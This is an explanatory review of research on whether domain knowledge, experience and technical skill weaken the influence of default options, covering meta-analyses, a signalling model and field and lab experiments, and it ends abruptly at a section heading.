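# Default effects among experts and technically skilled users

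## What is a default effect, and why might expertise weaken it?

A default is the option that applies if a person makes no choice. A phone comes with a ringtone, a job with a pension contribution rate, and a word processor with a font, and each stays until someone changes it, which many people never do. In organ donation, retirement saving and electricity tariffs, researchers have found that more people end up with the same option when it is the default than when they have to ask for it.

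It is much less clear whether experts behave this way too. The answer matters to anyone who sets defaults for specialists, such as hospitals that configure prescribing software, programmers who write cryptographic libraries for other programmers, and companies that make coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code. Software engineers decide how much a coding agent may do without asking them, and every agent comes with a default for this.

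### Measuring the effect of a default

An opt-out system includes people unless they decline, while an opt-in system includes them only if they sign up. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, define the default effect as the difference in choice between these two conditions. For a yes-or-no choice, it is the percentage of people who end up with an option when it is the default, minus the percentage who end up with it when it is not. In an organ donation experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, whose figures White repeats in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not, an effect of 40 percentage points.

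It is tempting to use a simpler number, the share of people who keep the default. A software company can read it straight off its logs. But some of the people who kept the option would have picked it anyway, and the default did nothing to them. Take an invented example, in which novices and experts choose between A and B:

| | Choose A when A is the default | Choose A when B is the default | Default effect |
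|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Experts | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

When A is the default, more experts than novices keep it, but mostly because the experts already want A. When B is the default, only 12% of experts keep it, compared with 60% of novices. Making A the default instead of B changes the outcome for only 2 in 100 experts, compared with 20 in 100 novices.

One keeping rate alone is compatible with almost any default effect, but with two options, the two keeping rates together determine it. If *a* is the share who choose A when A is the default, and *b* is the share who choose A when B is the default, the keeping rates are *a* and 1 − *b*. They add up to 1 + (*a* − *b*), which is 100% plus the default effect. The experts' rates add up to 90% + 12% = 102%, so their default effect is 2 percentage points. The novices' rates add up to 60% + 60% = 120%, so theirs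 is 20 percentage points.

The example also shows a problem with measuring the effect in percentage points. Only 12% of the experts choose B when B is the default, so switching the default to A could lower that figure by at most 12 points. It lowers it by 2, or one-sixth of the possible change. Among novices, it lowers the figure by 20 points out of a possible 60, or one-third. Experts are less susceptible by both measures, but the difference is tenfold in percentage points and only twofold as a share of the possible change. When nearly everyone in a group already thinks the default is the right choice, the effect in points is small partly because few people are left to switch.

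Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest using a third condition, in which people must choose and nothing is preselected, to see what people prefer without a default. In the organ donation experiment, 79% of people in this condition agreed to donate. That was 37 points more than under the opt-in default and 3 points fewer than under the opt-out default, so nearly all of the 40-point difference between the two came from the opt-in default.

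### Effort, endorsement and endowment

Why do people stay? The usual answer has three parts, which Dinner and colleagues set out in 2011 and Jachimowicz and colleagues adopt.

The first is effort, because switching takes work. If a gym membership renews every January unless the member cancels by letter, some people who stopped going in March will remain members. Thinking also takes effort, so people may check only whether a preselected option is good enough, without comparing it with the others.

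Endorsement means reading a default as advice. For example, a new washing machine starts on a 40-degree cotton programme, and an owner with no preference assumes the manufacturer thought this right for most loads. If people keep defaults for this reason, defaults should have less effect on those who distrust whoever set them, and one study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found this.

Endowment means that leaving the default feels like a loss. A car buyer who starts from the fully equipped model has to give up the heated seats to go without them, while a buyer who starts from the bare model just doesn't add them. The first buyer is more likely to end up with heated seats, even though the car and the price are the same.

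A default may involve all three causes at once, so observing a default effect does not show which of them produced it. To find out, experimenters have to vary one cause and hold the others constant, as one experiment on a pension default did by removing the implied advice.

### How large default effects are

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues is still the main source on the size of default effects. It pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total. The literature search ended in May 2017. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by an average of 27 percentage points.

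The results behind that average vary widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a negative one. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation; the rest reflects differences between the studies. *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* (Roth, Waldman and Erev, 2024) describes the two negative cases. In one, giving patients a preset colonoscopy appointment lowered the share who attended. In the other, which involved a hypothetical choice, parents were less willing to consent to a school vaccination against human papillomavirus when consent was the default.

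Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain why effect sizes varied across studies. Two trained coders, neither of them an author, rated how strongly each study's design involved endorsement, effort (which the paper calls ease) and endowment. Effects were larger in studies that involved more endorsement or endowment, though the endowment result fell short of conventional significance in a stricter analysis. Effort made no measurable difference, but this doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because the studies hardly varied it. Real institutions vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

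Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether the 27 points could be an artefact of journals preferring striking results. They used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds the studies that seem to be missing if results ought to scatter evenly around the average. It added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80. They advise caution about their bias checks because the studies differ so much.

Later corrections for publication bias have produced much smaller estimates, but they concern nudges in general, meaning changes in how options are presented that leave all of them open. A 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 papers on nudges had put their average effect at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed its data and got 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. Their closest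 category to defaults is "structure" nudges, which also includes other ways of arranging options. The estimate for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, with intervals that run from zero to above 0.4, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages near zero after correction, but were less pessimistic about defaults. They based that exception on the 2019 meta-analysis, so it is not independent evidence for default effects.

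The dispute has continued. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) accounts for both selective publication and researchers manipulating results to reach significance. It estimates the average effect of nudges at 0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, a curve centred on zero requires many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges had small effects and a few had large ones. Replication Index calculates that, even under the models behind the near-zero averages, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of between 0.26 and 0.44.

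None of these corrections isolates defaults. A smaller meta-analysis that does report them separately, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, pooled 14 default effects and got 0.58, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults seem to usually move choices in the expected direction, but 27 points is probably a generous estimate of the average effect and a poor forecast for any particular default. Effects also vary so much that two studies of novices could easily differ by 30 points, which limits what we can learn about expertise by comparing a study of experts with a separate study of novices. A fair test gives people with more and less expertise the same default.

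### Three things called expertise

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as domain-specific knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to reliably better performance. Considering the parts of this definition separately helps predict who follows defaults.

*Domain knowledge* is what a person knows about the subject of the choice. *Experience* is how often the person has made this same choice and seen how it turned out. People who have one often have the other, but not always. A pensions economist in a first job has plenty of domain knowledge but has never picked a contribution rate, while a caterer working for a sixth employer has picked several and may know little about compound interest. Larrick and Feiler explain that people learn from experience when feedback is prompt and accurate and the task is predictable, so repetition alone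 is not enough. People notice a bad printer setting within a minute, but they notice a bad pension choice only after thirty years, if at all.

*General technical skill* is the ability to find one's way around complicated systems, read documentation and reason with numbers. Research on expertise gives little reason to think that it carries over from one field to another. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but they lost this advantage when researchers placed the pieces at random. A brilliant programmer who has never studied cryptography is closer to a novice in that field than people might assume from the job title.

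### What each kind should change

Domain knowledge should matter most for endorsement, where people take the default as advice. Advice is most useful to someone who cannot judge the matter, and a textile chemist can judge for herself whether to wash cotton at 40 degrees. If she agrees with the manufacturer's setting, she will keep it, and a keeping rate would group her with people who followed it as advice. Knowledge could also strengthen endorsement, because a specialist who knows that a careful committee chose the default has more reason to trust it than a novice does. Experience should weaken endorsement too if the results are visible, because people can then rely on what happened last time. General technical skill is not a substitute for advice in this way, since it may tell a person how to change a setting without giving them a reason to change it.

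Effort is a more mixed case. Domain knowledge makes it quicker to work out what to choose, and experience makes it easier to carry out the change (the person knows where the switch is), as does general technical skill when the default is in software. But experts are often busy, and neither advantage makes their time less valuable. *The Limits of Defaults* gives some reason to think this matters. Across four experiments, defaults that favoured the desired behaviour had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. The paper's explanation is that people in a hurry rely on whatever cues are in front of them, which is not quite the same as saving effort. Under either explanation, an expert with very little time may choose much as a novice would.

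The prediction is less certain for endowment. Knowing more about heated seats does not obviously make them easier to give up. Experience might help. In their instructions to coders, Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested that people with little experience of a domain feel more attached to its defaults, but also that attachment grows when a default has been part of someone's life for a while. These were working assumptions for rating studies, and they did not test them in that work. Together, the assumptions imply that having chosen many times should weaken the attachment, having lived with one setting for years should strengthen it, and general technical skill should make no difference.

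Four predictions follow.

1. Domain knowledge should shrink default effects where the default works mainly as advice, and most visibly where knowledgeable people disagree with it. Where leaving the default takes real time, it should help much less.

2. Experience should weaken a default only if people soon see the results of their choices. It need not push them towards the better option, since, as Roth and colleagues found, experience can strengthen acceptance of one default and reverse acceptance of another.

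3. General technical skill should make switching easier and do little else. Technically skilled people outside their own field should follow implied advice about as much as anyone.

4. Experts short of time should keep some defaults that they would reject if somebody made them choose.

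## Do people who know more about a choice follow its default less?

In most direct comparisons, people who know more about a choice follow its default less. It is less clear whether the default effect disappears among specialists, because few researchers have tested them and the main study that did included no novices for comparison. A formal model helps show when knowledge should matter.

### A default as a message

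If people keep a default because they read it as advice, how far they should rely on it depends on whether they know more than the person who set it. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, turned this idea into a model. It has one default-setter, such as an employer, and many choosers. With two options, it works like this:

1. Chance determines which option is better for the choosers, with even odds.
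2. The default-setter receives a private hint, which is right with probability *q*. Each chooser receives a separate hint, which is right with probability *x*. Choosers differ in *x*, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (certainty), so the setter knows more than some of them and less than others.
3. The setter picks the default.
4. Each chooser combines the default with their own hint, then keeps the default or leaves it. Leaving costs nothing.

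The setter may also gain from what the chooser picks. Altmann and colleagues write the setter's payoff as *μU*(*z*) + *b*(*z*), where *U*(*z*) is what the chooser gets from choice *z*, *b*(*z*) is the setter's private gain from it, and *μ* is how much the setter cares about the chooser. If *μ* is high enough, the setter does best by choosing whichever default the hint favours, which reveals everything the setter knows. If *μ* is low enough, the default doesn't depend on the hint, and sensible choosers ignore it. In between, a default that goes against the setter's own interest is fully credible, while one that serves it is only partly credible. For example, customers have more reason to trust the default when a phone shop preselects its cheapest contract than when it preselects its most expensive one.

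Knowledge matters when the default and the chooser's own hint disagree. Suppose a well-meaning setter is right 80% of the time, a novice 60% and an expert 90%. If the default is A and the chooser's hint favours B, then either A is better and only the setter's hint was right, or B is better and only the chooser's was.

| | Setter right, chooser wrong (A is better) | Setter wrong, chooser right (B is better) | Probability that A is better |
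|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 73% |
| Expert | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 31% |

The novice should keep A and the expert should switch to B. With even starting odds and an honest setter, each should go with whoever is right more often.

The expert in this example still keeps 74% of defaults, even though the default never changes the expert's choice. This is because the two hints agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. The novice keeps every default.

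Altmann and colleagues tested the model on 288 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. In each of 50 rounds, a chooser judged whether a set of nine cards held more red or more black cards, and earned 50 cents for a correct answer. The chooser first saw either two or five of them. If these were four black cards and one red, "more black" was right 94% of the time. One red and one black card gave no information. A default-setter, who received a hint that was always 80% reliable, preselected one of the two answers. To leave this default, the chooser pressed a button and then picked an answer.

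The experimenters also varied what the setters were paid for. In one version, setters earned money when the chooser was right. In another, they earned money when the chooser said "red", whatever the cards were. In a mixed version, half the setters were of each type, and choosers did not know which type they faced.

| | Setters want a correct answer | Mixed setters | Setters want "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
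| Defaults that matched the setter's hint | 98% | 75% | 56% |
| Defaults that choosers kept | 90% | 74% | 58% |

In all three versions, choosers who knew more than the setter almost always rejected a default that contradicted their cards. Less informed choosers followed such defaults much more often, especially when the setter wanted them to be right.

They also trusted defaults somewhat too much. In the mixed version, if selfish setters always pick red, a red default appears 90% of the time when red is right and 60% of the time when black is right. That makes it only about as informative as a hint that is right 60% of the time. Choosers whose own cards were 69% or 77% reliable should therefore have rejected red defaults that contradicted their cards and accepted only black ones. They should have kept 20–30% of all contradictory defaults, but they kept 40–50%. When every setter wanted "red",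 they should have kept almost none, but they kept about 20%. Choosers with 77% reliable cards, who knew nearly as much as the setter, fared worst as a result. People with no information gained from defaults in every version.

The main advantage of this experiment is that it assigned information at random. The same student could be well informed in one round and uninformed in the next, so intelligence or personality cannot explain the difference. But choosers could work out how good their information was, which is rarely so easy outside a laboratory, and the model does not include effort or endowment.

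Those other causes probably matter. In the published version, *Communicating through Defaults*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) added an experiment in which people followed defaults more often than they accepted equally informative advice. If defaults worked only by conveying information, people should have followed both equally often. A small result from Kleiman-Lynch (2022) fits the information account better. In a hypothetical scenario where people had strong expectations about what the default would be, the default changed their choices only when it differed from what they expected. On that account, an expected default gives people little new information.

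### Comparing people by what they know

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't randomly assign knowledge, so they measure it and compare people who have more with people who have less. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) made the largest set of these comparisons in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*. In a series of experiments with members of an online survey panel, they compared the effects of defaults on people with different levels of domain knowledge, numeracy (skill with percentages, frequencies and probabilities) and socioeconomic status.

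In Study 1, 825 people answered five questions about money. One asked which of three credit cards would be best for someone who always pays the full balance, and another asked which of two debts to pay off first. The correct answer to each question was the one that would save the most money. For each question, participants were randomly assigned to see the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer preselected. They then took an 11-question numeracy test and a multiple-choice financial literacy quiz that covered shares, pension accounts and diversification. The measure of socioeconomic status averaged education, occupation and income.

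Participants chose correctly 62% of the time with a bad default, 71% with none and 78% with a good one. The default effect was larger for people with less financial literacy, less numeracy or lower status. It was more than 2.2 times as large in the bottom half for status as in the top half.

Mrkva and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In Study 1, each step from a bad default to none, or from none to a good one, multiplied those odds by 1.62 on average. This multiplier shrank by a quarter for each standard deviation of extra financial literacy (an odds ratio of 0.75). It was roughly 2.2 for a person one standard deviation below the average and 1.2 for a person one above.

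| | Participants | Choices | Correct answers | Domain knowledge | Numeracy | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 825 | Personal finance | Bad default 62%, none 71%, good 78% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Study 2 | 428 | Finance, shopping, energy saving | No nudge 42%, good nudge 56% | 0.80 | 0.97* | 0.77 |
| Study 4 | 305 | COVID-19 precautions | No default 64%, good 72% | 0.79* | 0.71 | 0.73 |
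| Study 5 | 212 panel members, 75 MBA students | Finance and a laptop purchase | Bad default 56%, none 60%, good 63% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.01* |

*Not statistically significant. Domain knowledge means health literacy in Study 4 and financial literacy elsewhere.*

Study 2 mixed defaults with two other nudges, sorting the options and offering fewer of them, so its ratios do not measure the effect of defaults alone. Its good defaults raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 55%. A $2 reward for a correct answer made people spend longer on the questions but did not improve their answers significantly or reduce the influence of financial literacy. Mrkva and colleagues attribute the missing numeracy result to a three-question test that measured numeracy poorly.

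Study 3 used a survey of American households, 753 of which included someone whose employer had automatically enrolled them in a pension. People who considered themselves sophisticated investors were less likely to have kept the default contribution or investments. However, these results show only whether people kept the default, not how much it influenced them, and the self-described sophisticated investors may have wanted something else.

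In Study 5, the default effect was more than five times as large among people with below-average financial literacy as among those above average. The study was partly an attempt to reach more knowledgeable people, and it included 75 MBA students at an elite university, who got 87% of the financial literacy questions right, compared with 64% for the panel. A supplementary experiment replicated the literacy and numeracy results, and they remained after the researchers accounted for conscientiousness and for how well people understood the questions.

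The main article has no separate test for the top scorers, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how much the most knowledgeable people still followed defaults. In Study 1, a multiplier of 1.2 per step means that someone who gets 80% of questions right with bad defaults would get about 86% right with good ones, which is a modest effect. In Study 5, the average difference between bad and good defaults was 7 percentage points. If equal numbers of people were above and below average in literacy, a fivefold difference would mean an effect of about 2 points for those above average and 12 for those below. In a sample this small, an effect of 2 points is practically indistinguishable from none.

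In Study 1, people with lower financial literacy kept the preselected option more often even on three questions with no correct answer, about a laptop, a painkiller and flight insurance. A simple difference in taste is not a good explanation, since the software varied which option it preselected. On questions with a correct answer, knowledgeable people may look resistant only because they already know it, so a default set to that answer changes few of their choices. The odds ratios make some allowance for this.

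Participants had little idea that the default affected them. In Study 1, they predicted 65% accuracy with a good default and 64% with a bad one. More financially literate participants were less affected, but they did not predict smaller effects for themselves.

#### Domain knowledge or general ability?

If resisting defaults depends on domain knowledge, health knowledge should weaken default effects in health decisions, and financial knowledge should not. Study 4 tested this in April 2020 with questions about masks, disinfection, symptoms and parcels. As the researchers expected, financial literacy made no detectable difference (a ratio of 1.02). The ratio for health literacy was 0.79, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance, perhaps because nearly everyone scored high on the health literacy test.

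Mrkva and colleagues found that numeracy questions about health significantly predicted smaller default effects, while general numeracy questions did not. But the two ratios were 0.79 and 0.81, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the two kinds of numeracy differ. The same caution applies to financial literacy and general intelligence in Study 2, where the ratios were 0.80 and 0.87. Financial literacy still predicted smaller default effects after they controlled for intelligence, so it is not just a proxy for intelligence. The evidence that knowledge has to be about the subject of the choice is suggestive, and the numeracy results show that a general skill can help when the choice depends on it.

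None of these studies shows that teaching people finance would make them less susceptible to defaults. The researchers randomised the defaults but not the knowledge, and people who know about finance differ from others in many ways. Some people may also know little about a choice because they were content to leave it to the default. In *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias* (Momsen and Schneider, 2022), about 2,300 people chose between two charity donations worth $100, and default effects were considerably larger when participants could avoid information about the options.

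In a later replication, Kleiman-Lynch and McKenzie (2023) gave 600 people one of the credit card questions from Study 1, always with the same bad default, a card with a low interest rate and no cash back. The imaginary cardholder paid in full every month, so the interest rate was irrelevant. People with higher financial literacy were more likely to leave the default for the correct card. But the study had no group without a default, and people who did not understand how interest works might have picked the low-rate card anyway. The result is consistent with a smaller default effect among financially literate people, but it could also appear if the default had no effect on anyone.

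Mrkva and colleagues mention one older, contrary result, from 2002, when Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse found that neither experience nor education changed the size of default effects.

### Environmental economists and carbon offsets

A high score on a financial quiz doesn't make someone an expert. In *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) studied specialists registering for the annual conference of the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists, held in Gothenburg in June 2008. The online registration form let participants offset the carbon emissions of their flights for €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. The website randomly showed each person a form with offsetting preselected, "I do not want to compensate" preselected, or neither preselected. In every version, an option had to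 be selected before the person could complete registration.

The analysis covered 240 people. The paper gives percentages but not group sizes. Only certain whole numbers fit those percentages, so the group sizes below are inferred from them. The confidence intervals are calculated from these inferred counts.

| Condition | People | Share who paid to offset | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
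| No default | 77 | 46.8% | 36–58% |
| Opt-in | 89 | 39.3% | 29–49% |
| Opt-out | 74 | 43.2% | 32–55% |

(The paper prints intervals only about 12 points wide. That is the width one would expect if each group had contained all 240 people.)

Löfgren and colleagues found a default effect of 3.9 percentage points, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. They conclude that default effects weaken with experience. They use "experience" to mean professional familiarity with climate policy and offsetting, which is closer to domain knowledge than to practice at making this choice.

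This result is evidence against a default effect as large as the published average, but the sample was too small to rule out a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between opt-out and opt-in runs from about −11 to +19 points, which excludes the 27-point average from the 2019 meta-analysis. In standard deviations, the estimate is about 0.09 and the upper limit 0.43, compared with a published average of 0.68. With groups this size, a true effect of 27 points would have produced a significant result more than 90% of the time, an effect of 15 points about half the time, and an effect of 10 points about a quarter of the time.

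The economists were probably less affected than the average participant in published studies, but they may well have been somewhat affected. If the published average is too high, as the publication-bias corrections suggest, the gap that expertise might explain is smaller. Splitting the sample does not help, because the groups become far too small to support a conclusion. Among people flying from outside Europe, 3 of 21 paid to offset under opt-out and 7 of 33 under opt-in, the opposite of what a default effect would produce.

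Even if the default really had no effect on the economists, the reason may be their firm views rather than their expertise. An environmental economist has probably decided long before registering whether offsets are worth buying, and a default lunch would be just as unlikely to sway a committed vegetarian who knows nothing about nutrition. Expertise and firm views are hard to separate because learning about a subject is one way to form firm views about it. The study excluded 41 people who had already offset their flights, and so lost some of those with the firmest views, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

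Switching may also have been too easy for the default to have an effect. It took one click in a form that people had to go through anyway. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues' earlier working paper, *Does experience eliminate the effect of a default option?* (2009), gave ease of switching as much prominence as experience. But ease of switching cannot be the whole explanation, because Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment found a 40-point effect online, where switching took almost no effort, and the card players in Bonn could also leave a default with a couple of clicks.

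The subject of the choice may matter too. Environmental defaults tend to have smaller effects than consumer ones, according to *Defaults are not the same by default*, Columbia Business School's summary of the 2019 meta-analysis. They still affected carbon offsetting in two experiments. In a field experiment, *Can Defaults Save the Climate?* (Araña and León, 2013) found that people were more likely to accept payments for offsetting under an opt-out system. *Air passenger willingness to pay for carbon offsets* (2025) also found a significant difference between opt-in and opt-out when participants chose between trips with real money at stake.

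Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs*, studied 11,159 customers on an airline's offsetting website. Customers used a slider to split their money between expensive sustainable aviation fuel and cheaper tree planting. They left the slider exactly at its starting position in about 43% of choices, and were less likely to do so when that position cost more. These customers had already decided to offset, though, and the airline did not fully randomise the starting positions.

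Ordinary people therefore seem to follow defaults when buying offsets, while the economists in Gothenburg did so less, if at all. That makes expertise, or the firm views that come with it, a better explanation of the difference than the one-click form. But this comparison is between studies with different prices, forms and populations.

### Specialists choosing lunch

Specialists can be strongly influenced by defaults when the choice is outside their speciality. Hansen, Schilling and Malthesen (2019), in *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices*, randomised the lunch question on the registration forms for three Danish conferences. On one form the default was a meat buffet, and people could write in if they wanted a vegetarian dish. On the other the default was a vegetarian buffet, and people could write in for a non-vegetarian dish.

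| Conference participants | People | Vegetarian when meat was the default | Vegetarian when vegetarian was the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, officials and staff representatives in public health | 108 | 2% | 87% | 85 points |
| Policymakers in consumer regulation | 112 | 6% | 86% | 80 points |
| Members of an association of graduates | 110 | 12.5% | 89% | 76.5 points |

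These are probably among the largest default effects anywhere. The participants in the middle row were attending a conference on consumer behaviour, but their knowledge of the subject did not noticeably weaken the default's effect on their lunch choices.

However, leaving the default on these forms meant asking the organisers to prepare a separate dish, and some people may have kept quiet out of politeness. Many people are also happy with either lunch, at least for a day. At the two conferences with data on gender, the default had a smaller effect on men, who probably had stronger preferences. It raised the share who had the vegetarian lunch from 7% to 63% among men and from 10% to 95% among women. The men presumably did not know more about the choice than the women did. If they wanted meat more, preferences alone can reduce a default effect by almost 30 percentage points, and they may also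 explain the result for the economists in Gothenburg.

### Knowing more and feeling sure

In the card experiment, people could calculate how much they knew. Elsewhere they have to guess, and they may reject a default because they feel competent, whether or not they are. Mrkva and colleagues found some evidence that feelings are involved. In their Study 5, less numerate people reported more anxiety about the decisions, and more anxious people were more affected by defaults. The researchers did not manipulate anxiety, so it may not have caused the larger default effects. They also leave open whether people who know a lot but doubt themselves would follow defaults as novices do.

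*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research on advice and concludes that experts take less of it mainly because they are confident in their own competence. Advice differs from a default because a person who ignores advice still has to choose something, but it isolates the effect of endorsement. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice from an AI, people with more investment expertise moved less towards the AI's recommendation than people with less expertise, even though they gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust. This analysis was exploratory and included relatively few experts.

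In the model, experts leave a default only when they have better information than the person who set it, so leaving improves their choices. Experts who overestimate their knowledge will also leave good defaults. Research on advice supports this, since experts tend to discount recommendations that are better than their own judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites a study in which professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

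## Does practice with a choice weaken its default?

Practice can weaken a default's effect, strengthen it, or turn people against the default. Which of these happens seems to depend on how often following the default has turned out well, and much less on its average benefit. People who learn from their own results may therefore reject a protective default, which has a small disadvantage each time but guards against a rare, serious harm.

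The environmental economists in Gothenburg knew a lot about carbon offsets, but Löfgren and colleagues observed each of them choosing only once. To measure the effect of practice, experimenters have to give people the same choice many times and show them the results.

### A default that usually pays less

Roth and colleagues tested whether practice weakens a default in two preregistered web studies, with 180 and 165 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, one of which was labeled the recommended default. After every choice, participants saw how many points each option had yielded. Those with more points had a better chance of a $1.50 bonus.

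The default paid between −10 and 10 points on each trial, with an average of zero. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of two conditions, which differed in what the alternative paid:

| Condition | Alternative compared with the default | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 0.1 points less on every trial | −0.1 points |
| Protective | 1 point more on 90% of trials, 10 points less on 10% | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points |

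The default was better on average by the same small amount in both conditions, but in the protective condition the alternative paid more nine times out of ten.

In Study 1, participants clicked one of two keys, so accepting the default took as much work as rejecting it. In Study 2, the computer preselected the default, and participants had to wait two seconds before moving on, which reduced the time they could save by accepting it.

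| Share who accepted the default | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Just over 70% | 90% |
| Dominant condition, all 100 trials | 88% | 89% |
| Protective condition, all 100 trials | 36% | 33% |

Acceptance in the protective condition fell sharply almost at once. In Study 1 it dropped to about 25% within 20 trials, with much of the drop straight after the first choice, and then recovered to about 40%. In Study 2 it was down to 38% by the third trial and fell a little further after that. Roth and colleagues had wrongly expected a slow, steady change in Study 1. Before Study 2 they registered a new prediction about the average rates, which was correct.

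The researchers call the result in the protective condition a reverse default effect. The computer shuffled the positions of the two options before every trial, so anyone who ignored the label would have picked the default half the time. Participants picked it much less often, so many must have used the label to identify and avoid it.

The label was the only way to tell the options apart, and so to identify the one that usually paid more. Outside the laboratory, people can normally recognise an option whether or not it is the default. Roth and colleagues used a computer model to predict what would happen if the two options stayed in fixed positions. Over 100 trials, the share of choices for the safe option would fall from 73% to 46% if it was the default, and from 50% to 40% if there was no default. The gap would shrink from 23 points to 6, so practice would remove about three-quarters of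 the default effect without reversing it. They did not test this version with real people.

The mistake also had little effect on participants' scores. Rejecting the default on all 100 trials would have lowered a participant's score by 10 points on average, no more than they could gain or lose on a single trial. People may take more care when they could lose more by making a mistake.

### Learning from a few past cases

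Roth and colleagues explain the result by saying that people behave as if they recall a few similar past cases and repeat whatever worked best in those. In the simplest version, a person draws five past trials at random. In the protective condition, the chance that none of the five includes a large loss is 0.9⁵, or 59%. When that happens, the alternative looks better and the person rejects the default. If one of the five includes a large loss, the alternative's total is 4 × 1 − 10 = −6 points compared with the default, and the person accepts the default.

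This rule predicts that people will accept the default 41% of the time, close to the rate in the later trials of Study 1. In the dominant condition the default looks better in every possible sample, so the rule predicts 100% acceptance, somewhat more than the 88% and 89% that Roth and colleagues observed.

Roth and colleagues also tested whether a few participants were simply reacting to the previous result. How closely a person's choices followed that result did not predict whether they rejected the protective default at the end. Participants who accepted the default in the first two trials were somewhat more likely to accept it in the last 20, so habits from outside the experiment may have persisted to some extent.

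Studies often find that people who learn from feedback neglect rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish between decisions based on experience and those based on a description. A patient can read about a drug's side effects on the package insert, but someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has only past experience to go on. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev reports that people are too sensitive to rare outcomes when they first read about them, but that feedback leads most people to act as if "it won't happen to me".

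People may be less likely to neglect rare harms when those harms are the most serious. In an experiment on gains and losses, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people underweighted rare outcomes, but to a lesser degree when those outcomes were also extreme.

Long practice doesn't necessarily teach people to give rare harms enough weight. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a physician who has seen many patients but relies on a few recent or memorable cases. Such a physician may underweight a rare harm much as a beginner would.

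### A harm that occurs once in 500 actions

Suppose a default makes people confirm every action. Confirming takes ten seconds and prevents a harm that would otherwise occur once in 500 actions. If each action carries the same independent risk, someone who turns the default off has a (499/500)ⁿ chance of seeing no harm in *n* actions.

| Actions without the default | Chance of seeing no harm |
|---|---|
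| 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

After 100 actions, about 82 in 100 people have saved nearly 17 minutes and lost nothing. They remember correctly that nothing went wrong, but they can learn little from this about whether turning the default off was a good idea, because that depends on how bad the harm is. Skipping 500 confirmations saves about 83 minutes and leads to one harm on average, so the default is worth keeping if the harm would take more time than that. It is therefore worth keeping if the harm is losing a day's work, even though about four in five people would not have experienced that loss after 100 actions.

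More practice helps only if people draw on all of it when they judge the risk. Someone who has taken 5,000 actions without the default has probably seen about ten harms. But if they judge the risk from five actions recalled at random, there is a 99% chance that none of the five caused harm.

Pooling records works better. If 20 colleagues take 100 actions each, about 16 will see no harm, but there is only about a 2% chance that all 20 will see none. *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (2020), a study of security updates, also suggests asking users to choose a default updating policy before they gain experience.

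In a ten-period insurance experiment, only a few people dropped their cover after several periods without a loss (Wharton Risk Center, *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, 2018).

### Defaults that are usually right

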